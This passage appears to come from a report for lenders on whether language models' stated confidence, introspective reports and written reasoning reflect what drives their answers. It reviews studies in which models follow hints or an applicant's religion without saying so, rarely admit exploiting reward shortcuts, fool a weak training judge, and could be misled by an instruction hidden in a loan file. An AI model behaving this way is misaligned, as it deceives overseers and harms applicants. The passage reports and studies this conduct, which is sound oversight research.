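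The training failed. On new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly every example with a low target, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question.

The researcher then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the preregistered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. The improved model gave almost only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups rather than to state a probability. Its accuracy on trivia had still dropped to 49.7%, so a lender that trained a model this way would have to revalidate its decisions as well as its confidence.

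*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) aims for stated confidence that matches the agreement among a model's own repeated answers. In ordinary models, the two often don't match. When Sarfati and colleagues made Eternis-Forecaster's sampling more random, agreement among its answers fell from 66% to 30%, while its stated confidence stayed near 50%.

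In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses and the training strengthens those that earn more reward than the group's average. Here each response contains a confidence for every sentence. The reward depends mainly on how well those figures match the agreement among samples, but also on correctness, calibration to accuracy and format. The new element is that the model also predicts its own success. If $F_{\text{gold}}$ is the share of sentences whose confidence matches closely enough, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the model's prediction of that share, then

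$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

For responses that match better than average, training multiplies the part of the learning signal that concerns matching by 1 + *Z*. If the true share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0 gives 1.36. Among these responses, training therefore favours those whose share the model predicted more accurately.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

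| Model | Match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new method | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, new method | 0.83 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |

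The last three models had prompts designed to improve the match but no additional training. The small trained models reported their own consistency better than these much larger ones, but they were wrong far more often. The main method used training questions on which the model had given itself very high or very low marks for expressing its uncertainty. Training on random questions instead reduced Qwen's accuracy to 23%.

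Liu and colleagues also used a second language model to turn the figures into phrases such as "probably", which weakened the match only slightly. These phrases may read more naturally than percentages, but a bank would have to validate the second model as well.

The main weakness of training a model to match its stated confidence to agreement across samples is that the model can consistently repeat a wrong answer. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Even if the training worked perfectly, the model would state high confidence in such errors. That success also would not show that the stated confidence comes from the computation behind the answer.

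### A guarantee that does not rely on the model's word

Conformal prediction takes another approach. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, however poorly the model judges itself. It starts from *n* calibration cases with known answers. For each case, the score is one minus the probability the model gave the right answer, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. If the user accepts an error rate of α, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position

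$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores run from smallest to largest (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new case *x*, the set contains every answer *j* whose probability $p_j(x)$ is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\, j : 1 - p_j(x) \le \hat q \,\}$$

Suppose a bank sorts loans into low, medium and high risk, has nine calibration cases and accepts an error rate of 20%. Then *k* is 8. If the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.55, so the set includes every category with a probability of at least 0.45. A loan with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gets the set {low}, and the software can process it. A loan with probabilities of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.06 gets {low, medium} and goes to a person. If no category reaches 0.45, the set is empty, and the case should also go to a person.

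The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same population as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. A model with inaccurate probabilities still meets the target, but a poor model produces larger sets, and more cases go to people.

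AWS, Amazon's cloud division, demonstrated the method in *Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS*, a post that promotes its own services. The test used Llama 3 8B and exam questions in subjects such as econometrics and marketing, not bank data. Calibration on 306 questions gave a threshold of 0.85, so each set included every option with a probability of at least 15%. The sets contained the right answer 92% to 94% of the time, against a target of 90%. About 40% of ordinary questions went to a person, compared with 59% in a batch with added difficult questions. A bank can therefore use the size of the sets to detect trouble before it learns any outcomes.

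The guarantee applies to the sets as a whole, not to the cases the software decides alone. In the AWS test, the model was right on 92% to 94% of those cases, but the theorem does not guarantee that accuracy. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all applicants. If 80% of applicants are salaried and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, a bank meets a 90% target even if the rate for self-employed applicants is only 70%. Calculating a separate threshold for each group fixes this, provided each group has enough calibration cases.

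The method also needs calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and these are hard to get in lending. If a recession changes how applicants repay, the guarantee does not hold until the bank recalibrates. The bank also has repayment outcomes only for people it accepted, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of applicant it usually refuses.

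## Whether models can report their own internal states

Besides asking a language model how confident it is, a bank might want to ask whether anything unusual influenced its decision, such as tampering with the model or an instruction that an applicant hid in a loan file. The model will answer fluently whether or not it can detect such an influence. Its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so it can write a convincing account of an internal state without having access to that state.

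A model's report about its internal state counts as introspection if that state caused the report and the model did not infer it from general knowledge or from the text. To test this, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its report changes too. They also check whether an observer who saw only the visible text could have guessed the same thing.

### Inserting a concept into the activations

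Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter requirements. A model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating a phrase from training. The state must also influence the report directly rather than through the model's earlier output, because a model that has already written about bread three times can infer from that text that it is thinking about bread.

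Lindsey's last requirement is that the model must register that it is in the state. If researchers stimulate the part of a model that favours the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because that word is now the most likely. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an unexpected thought, since making a particular word more likely doesn't directly produce a "yes". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence.

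In *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Anthropic announced the results of experiments that one of its researchers ran on its Claude models. To get a direction representing a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the direction to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

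He repeated this with 50 randomly chosen words and used another model to grade the answers. To succeed, a model had to say it detected a thought, name the right concept, report the detection before writing the word, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best insertion layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an insertion.

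Most trials failed. When the insertion was weak, the model usually denied detecting anything. In one trial, Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the insertion was strong, the concept took over the model's response. A model with "dust" inserted described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

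Inserting a concept might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by inserting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it did not say yes more often. Claiming a detection might also have been the easiest way for the model to mention a word it was inclined to write. When Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials.

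The model could correctly report that something had been inserted and still give a false account of what it was. At a suitable strength, it detected the reverse of a concept's direction about as often as the original, but the words it then named followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made them up.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he inserted the concept of bread into its activations earlier in the conversation, it more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Inserting an unrelated concept, or inserting bread only after the forced answer, had less effect. The model was evidently using its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word.

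### Why a model reports an insertion

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) studied how open models detect insertions. Gemma 3 27B and the much larger Qwen3 235B detected some insertions without false alarms under three versions of the prompt, including one with a note that insertions were rare and an instruction to be cautious. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning insertions, false alarms rose and detections fell.

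The researchers also tested whether the inserted concepts merely pushed the model along a single direction that favours "yes". If so, a direction and its opposite could not both produce a detection. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, they steered the model from one concept towards the other, then in reverse. Both directions produced a detection in 23.3% of the pairs, so a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation.

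Researchers traced a model's answer about whether a concept had been inserted to two groups of features, which are recurring patterns of activation. One group, in later layers, promotes "No" by default. The other, just after the insertion, responds to disturbances in many different directions and suppresses the first group. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which helps explain how a model can detect an insertion but misname the concept.

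The ability to detect an inserted thought seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials where none had been inserted, roughly as often as when one had. In OLMo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

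Other training seems to suppress models' ability to report their internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse.

Gemma also missed some concepts much more often than others. It detected 258 of the 500 concepts in fewer than 32% of trials. Concepts that resembled the more detectable ones tended to be easier to put into words, with a rank correlation of 0.61. If ordinary internal states behave similarly, a model's failure to report a state is weak evidence that the state is absent, especially when no word describes it well.

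### Introspection or a response to anything unusual

Inserting a concept rules out the possibility that a model succeeds just by reading the text, which is a weakness of some other tests of introspection. In those tests, researchers sort sentences into groups according to a model's activations, show the model examples from each group and ask it to classify new sentences. The groups may also differ in ways that anyone reading the sentences could detect, so the model could classify them correctly without access to its activations.

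*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can report their own internal states by comparing them with simple classifiers that received only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers matched or beat the models. In one test, Gemma 3 27B had to predict how strongly it held a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that saw only the names involved.

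In Lindsey's test, a model cannot tell from the prompt alone whether researchers have inserted a concept. Singh and colleagues object that a model that passes may be recognizing the insertion or may be responding to anything unusual in its state. The test cannot distinguish the two because the model's state is unusual exactly when researchers have inserted a concept.

They distinguished between these explanations with a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. On ordinary trials, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both models also often reported an inserted thought under the gaslight prompt.

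That result could be an artefact of the answer choices, since none of them let a model report that it had recognized the odd prompt. The researchers therefore added a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "insertion" too often, while Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern and then failed with three options. The researchers could not test Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to its activations.

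Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this failure does not prove that the models lack introspection. A model might monitor the content of its states without being able to tell where that content came from. Success would not have proved that the models introspect either, because a simple program could detect insertions by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became too large, without representing its own state in any richer sense.

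Singh and colleagues thank Lindsey for feedback but do not include a reply from him. Lindsey's paper had already suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and the features that Macar and colleagues found fit that description quite well. Macar and colleagues published two months before the critique, so their results are not a response to it. The two sides seem to agree on much of the evidence and to disagree mainly about how much the word "introspection" should imply.

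According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) makes the related criticism that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the inserted concept.

A bank could use an anomaly detector regardless of how philosophers classify it, but the bank would still need to know where an anomaly came from. If an applicant hides an instruction in a loan file and the model attributes the resulting anomaly to tampering with its activations, the bank's staff will inspect the model instead of the file.

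### A test with stricter controls

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could not usefully detect changes to their own computation. He altered their activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, for instance by setting some to zero or rescaling them, and asked whether their computation had changed. He compared their answers with those from sham trials, in which he asked the same question but altered nothing.

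He added two more controls. The first was a random disturbance, which he tried to match to the real alteration by its effect on the model's output, but he achieved a close match in only one model. The second was a separate copy of the model that received only the visible text, to measure how much could be guessed from that text alone. When he asked about the change before the model had answered the benchmark question, the copy received only the question.

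The largest test covered two of the models and 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials. The models' answers distinguished altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.5007, practically chance. Ferrara calculates that any real advantage is smaller than 0.15 percentage points. A test of all eight models with 508 pairs also found no overall advantage. Some models failed by giving nearly the same answer every time. Qwen 2.5 7B always reported that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials.

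A null result like this could mean that the alterations left no trace or that the test was not sensitive enough. Ferrara checked both possibilities. A probe identified altered activations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. He also trained a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration. When tested with directions it had not seen in training, it answered correctly in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials. The ordinary models' activations therefore contained information about the alterations that their answers did not convey.

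In two of the eight models, stated confidence separated right reports from wrong ones better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.647 for Qwen and 0.587 for GLM-4 9B. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, so it was right on every sham trial and wrong on every altered one. Its confidence still carried some information about the alterations, averaging 0.86 on the sham trials and 0.62 on the altered ones. Ferrara regards the result for GLM-4 as only suggestive, partly because he picked out the two largest of eight estimates without correcting for that choice.

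These results don't necessarily contradict the successful detections in larger models. Lindsey found that random directions were harder to detect than meaningful concepts, and Ferrara's alterations had no particular meaning. Ferrara also required answers in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues had found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 27B, though not in the larger Qwen3 235B. Model size, the kind of alteration and the answer format may all have contributed to the null result.

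### Asking can change the state

Asking a model to report its internal state may also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this with four emotional or mental states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity). They trained probes for these states in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then followed each model through 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, and removed the question and answer before continuing.

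Researchers compared the probe's reading at the start of the model's rating with its reading at the start of the model's reply to the next ordinary message, and found a typical difference of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's previous response moved the reading just as far, so being asked to rate something was enough to cause the shift, even when the question didn't mention feelings.

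The ratings mostly reflected the models' internal states after the question. A rise of one standard deviation in the probe's reading before the question went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for readings after the question. Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along the probes' directions, which moved the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings therefore had an internal cause, but it was largely not the state the researchers wanted to measure.

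The ratings also often failed to distinguish one state from another. In 23 of the 32 combinations, a rating was at least as closely related to the probe for a different state as to the probe for its own, so a rating of "interest" might be a better measure of wellbeing than of interest. Larger models' ratings were no more specific.

The probe may pick up the number the model is about to write as well as the state, which would partly explain why the relationship is stronger after the question. It would not explain why the relationship is weak before the question. The study did not test confidence in an answer, which may be less affected by the question. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stored an evaluation of its answer before it reached the request for a rating. But a hospital that asks a model to rate its doubts after each case should check whether the question changes the model's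 later advice.

### Testing what a model does

Another way to avoid these problems is to test whether a model uses information about itself, without asking it to describe anything. Psychologists test animals this way, and Ackerman applied the idea to language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). In one game, a model could answer a question itself or give it to a teammate, so it did best by giving away the questions it was likely to get wrong. In another, the model was told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was, and had to choose again. To avoid repeating the mistake, it had to work out what it had probably said.

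Ackerman found growing evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, but the abilities were coarse and depended on the context. Such tests need their own controls because a model could decline the right questions just because they look hard to anyone. A hospital would then learn about the questions, not about the model's knowledge of itself. The tests suit referral better than explanation, because a model that declines the right cases is useful even if it can't say why.

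### What an auditor would need

None of these studies sets a detection rate that would be good enough for an auditor. The answer depends on how common the problem is. If a share *p* of decisions involves a hidden fault, the model reports a fraction *d* of those faults, and it raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of the sound decisions, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

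Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 decisions involve such a fault. An auditor who wants to catch 90 of them, and wants at least half the alarms to be real, can accept at most 90 false alarms among the 9,900 sound decisions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. The table applies the rates from the experiments to the same 10,000 decisions.

| Model and test | Detection | False alarms | Faults caught | Sound decisions flagged |
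|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, told about insertions | 20% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Opus 4.1, asked only if anything was unusual | 42% | 20% | 42 | 1,980 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 64 | 723 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 90% | 95 | 8,910 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, specially trained | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |

The 20% for Opus counts only trials in which it also named the concept, while the other rows count any report that something had happened. The zeros are uncertain, because a model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, Opus would flag nearly 300 sound decisions while catching 20 faults. To show that the rate is below 0.9%, the auditor would need about 330 trials with no false alarms.

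The second row is closest to what an auditor could do, because nobody can warn a model about a fault they don't yet know exists. Opus answered yes to 20% of these questions when Lindsey had inserted nothing. When he had inserted a concept, it answered yes to 42%, but only 2 of its 50 answers suggested that it recognized the concept. He had also chosen the layer and strength that worked best in the main test, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

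Only the specially trained model comes close to the auditor's target, and Ferrara trained and tested it on one kind of alteration at one layer. As with confidence, a bank with access to the activations could use a probe instead. Ferrara's probes made no errors on 48 test cases at some layers closer to the output. But the probes too learned from labelled examples of the alteration they had to find, and a bank is unlikely to have labelled examples of tampering it has never seen.

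## Whether models state the reasons that moved them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought often reads like the reasons that credit law requires a lender to give. A lender that wants to use it has to know whether it includes the factors that changed the decision. Researchers can test this by adding a factor themselves, so they have a known cause to look for in the text.

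### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer credited to an authority, and found that models followed these features without mentioning them in their reasoning (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

In Young's version, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced it. A second model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is

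$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 120 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 60%. Some of the 200 switches may be unrelated to the hint, because a model can change its answer when asked twice. If another 24 answers moved to the two other options, an average of 12 each, then about 12 of the switches to the hinted answer were probably chance too. Excluding those 12 raises the rate to 120 out of 188, or 64%.

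The disclosure rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows the hint, so an auditor needs both that rate and the share of all cases in which the model follows the hint without disclosing it. For this model, that share was 16%, or 80 of 500 cases. A model that followed only 50 of the 500 hints and disclosed 10 of them would have a much lower disclosure rate, 20%, but would follow the hint without disclosing it in only 8% of cases.

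### What current models disclose

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers asked the models for opinions, for instance on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and included a clue to the user's own views. The clue either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a document the model had looked up. The researchers counted the reasoning as disclosure only if it expressed an intention to tailor the answer to the preference.

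All 15 models disclosed less often when the clue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. For OLMo 3.1 32B, disclosure was 77 percentage points lower for clues from a tool than for clues in the user's message, and for GLM 5.2 it was 8 points lower. The 11 models checked for understanding of the clues identified the preference more than 80% of the time. Models also disclosed stated preferences more often than inferred ones when they had rated both clues about equally clear.

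These results are discouraging for lenders, whose models would often retrieve an application as a set of documents. Every model had its lowest disclosure rate when it had to infer information from a tool result, as a lender's model might infer an applicant's religion from a donation on a bank statement. The study tested users' opinions, though, and the gap could be larger or smaller for applicants' characteristics.

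A lender might try to fix this by instructing the model to cite its sources. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between undisclosed influence from tool results and from user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from user messages increased. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

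Young's test covered 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it influenced. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and on the definition of disclosure. The table shows this for the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt.

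| Hint | Reasoning relies on the hint | Reasoning mentions the hint, or a panel finds reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the middle column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the right-hand column, software accepted any phrase that referred to the hint, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases. A model that notes the professor's opinion, says it will work out the answer independently and then gives the professor's answer has mentioned the hint without saying that the hint affected its answer. A vendor that quotes a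 disclosure rate should therefore say which definition it used.

Models usually disclose much less in the final answer than in the reasoning before it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so some may have been keeping their replies short. Either way, a lender that stores only the final text would lose most of the acknowledgements.

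*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used the same six categories of hint and found much lower rates. According to Young, it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, whereas Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher recent figures do not show that models have become more open about their reasons.

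Anthropic also found that further reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes improved disclosure modestly, but the improvement then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints as a shortcut to reward, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding right answers does not directly encourage a model to describe how it reached them.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies a problem with raising the disclosure rate directly. If researchers steer a model's activations and it begins to mention a hint, the hint may have had no effect on the answer, which would make the new statement false. Steering may also have drawn the model's attention to the hint and made it more influential.

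*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults in ordinary prompts, without artificial hints. When asked separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. If a model can so easily argue for contradictory answers, its arguments are unlikely to be what produced them.

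### Changing one fact about an applicant

The same method works for regulated decisions if researchers change a fact in the file instead of adding a hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, job applications and university admissions. For each application, software wrote two versions that were meant to differ in only one characteristic, such as the applicant's sex. The researchers looked for characteristics that systematically shifted decisions but that the models rarely cited in their reasoning.

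Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. In its reasoning, it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable problem when refusing and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving. A refusal notice based on that reasoning would cite debt and omit religious affiliation.

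A single pair could differ by chance, since a model may decide the same application differently on a second run. The researchers therefore compared how many decisions flipped in each direction, because the two numbers should be about equal if chance is the only cause. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. The total number of flipped decisions can be larger than the net difference. For example, if 150 applications succeeded only with the minority religion and 57 only with the majority one, 207 decisions would have flipped to produce a net difference of 93.

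Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A compliance officer who searched the reasoning for references to religion would miss most of these cases. Five of the seven models also approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without citing sex. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that showed good English by 4.8 points and formally written ones by 4.4 points.

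All the undisclosed effects of sex and race in the main tests favoured women and minority applicants. This would not protect a lender, because the ECOA prohibits discrimination by sex, race or religion whichever group benefits. The direction of these effects is less certain than their existence, because the software that rewrote the applications may have changed more than it should have. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate characteristics for problems like this, and acknowledge that some flawed ones may have remained. The loan applications were synthetic, and several of the models were more than a year old by late 2026.

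The test also counts a characteristic as disclosed when the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant, which is a problem for audits. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to underwriting. If the background did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant would be worse than not mentioning it, but the test would still count it as disclosed. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply particular biases and hide them. The test found 34 of the 40 hidden biases.

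A model can also overstate how much a factor mattered. In the credit decisions that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined, Claude rated an applicant's foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. But weights fitted to the models' actual decisions showed that the models used protected characteristics less than the lending benchmark did. Although fitted weights simplify what a model does, a lender that copied Claude's ratings into its notices might report discrimination that had not occurred.

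Tests using medical cases give less direct evidence. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns in patient descriptions and compared GPT-4.1's explanations across about 69,000 items. The explanations were similar overall, but the cited risk factors, the guidelines and the order of possible diagnoses sometimes changed, even when the final diagnosis did not. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because sex affects the risk of many diseases. But a doctor who sees only one version cannot tell that the pronoun influenced the list of risk factors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds race and sex to otherwise identical cases, and treats the stability of answers and the absence of stereotypes in explanations as separate from accuracy.

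A lender could ask the model what would have changed its decision instead of why it refused, which resembles the explanation the Court of Justice suggested. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models usually give a change that would reverse their decision but is much larger than necessary. For example, a model might answer that it would have approved an applicant who earns €45,000 if she had earned €90,000, when €52,000 would have been enough. The answer is true, but it could discourage her from applying again after a modest raise.

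Ordinary software can find a better answer by rerunning the application with different incomes. It tries an income halfway between €45,000 and €90,000, keeps the half of the range in which the decision changes, and repeats. Ten runs narrow the range from €45,000 wide to about €44. This works only if the model's decisions are stable and a higher income never counts against an applicant, but the lender can test both conditions.

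### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get more honest reports by separating them from the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

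In ordinary reinforcement learning, admitting a fault can reduce a model's reward. If an answer earns 0.9 by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, and an admission would cancel that reward, the model does better by not admitting it. In OpenAI's method, the answer keeps its 0.9 whatever the confession contains. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, so if an honest confession earns 1 and a false one earns 0, the model does better by admitting the fault. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researchers compared this to an anonymous tip line, except that the model collects a reward for turning itself in and keeps what it gained from the misconduct.

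One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number in brackets after each sentence, even though the first "12-word" sentence had 11 words. In its confession, it admitted missing the requirement. In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions during training. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions.

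Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, not of violations, so 1,000 responses would include 44 unconfessed violations. If the model broke instructions in 500 of those responses, it did not confess to 8.8% of its violations, but if it broke them in only 100, it did not confess to 44%.

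OpenAI also distinguishes false admissions, where the model followed its instructions but confessed to a violation, but its announcement doesn't include their average rate. A bank would need that rate because, as with reports of hidden faults, false admissions could outnumber real ones if violations are rare.

Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. This suggests that deliberate concealment was rare, but it leaves out the failures that matter most for notices of refusal. Suppose a bank tells a model to ignore religion, but religion still affects the model's decisions. If the model can't detect that influence, it can report that it complied without being deceptive. The experiments on inserted states give little reason to assume that it could detect it.

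The training doesn't remove this limit, because it uses no labels showing whether the model complied. The judge rewards an account supported by evidence, on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that convinces it. That assumption is more plausible for a miscounted sentence, which the judge can check in the text, than for the effect of an applicant's name on a decision.

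Other honesty training has a similar limit. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got the best results by training models on general anti-deception examples and prompting them to be honest. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so a model that sincerely gives the wrong reason is not lying under that definition.

OpenAI calls its work, which used little computation and data, a proof of concept. For a lender, confessions are better suited to checking whether a model followed procedure than to finding the reasons for its decisions. A model could report that it skipped a required document, and staff could verify this from the record.

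### When written reasoning is useful evidence

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete accounts as false. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across many layers into a few sentences, so it must leave things out. When they ran the test on three small models, it classified at least 80% of the answers influenced by hints as unfaithful. They then checked whether the reasoning in those cases had affected the answer.

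In one check, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, with a high of 60%. In another, training Llama 3.2 3B to unlearn individual reasoning steps changed its answer in at least half of the cases where the check was possible. The reasoning therefore often affected the answer even when it did not mention the hint.

They also asked whether a model would disclose the hint if it had more chances. If *n* sampled responses follow the hint and *c* of them disclose it, the probability that at least one of *k* responses discloses it is

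$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

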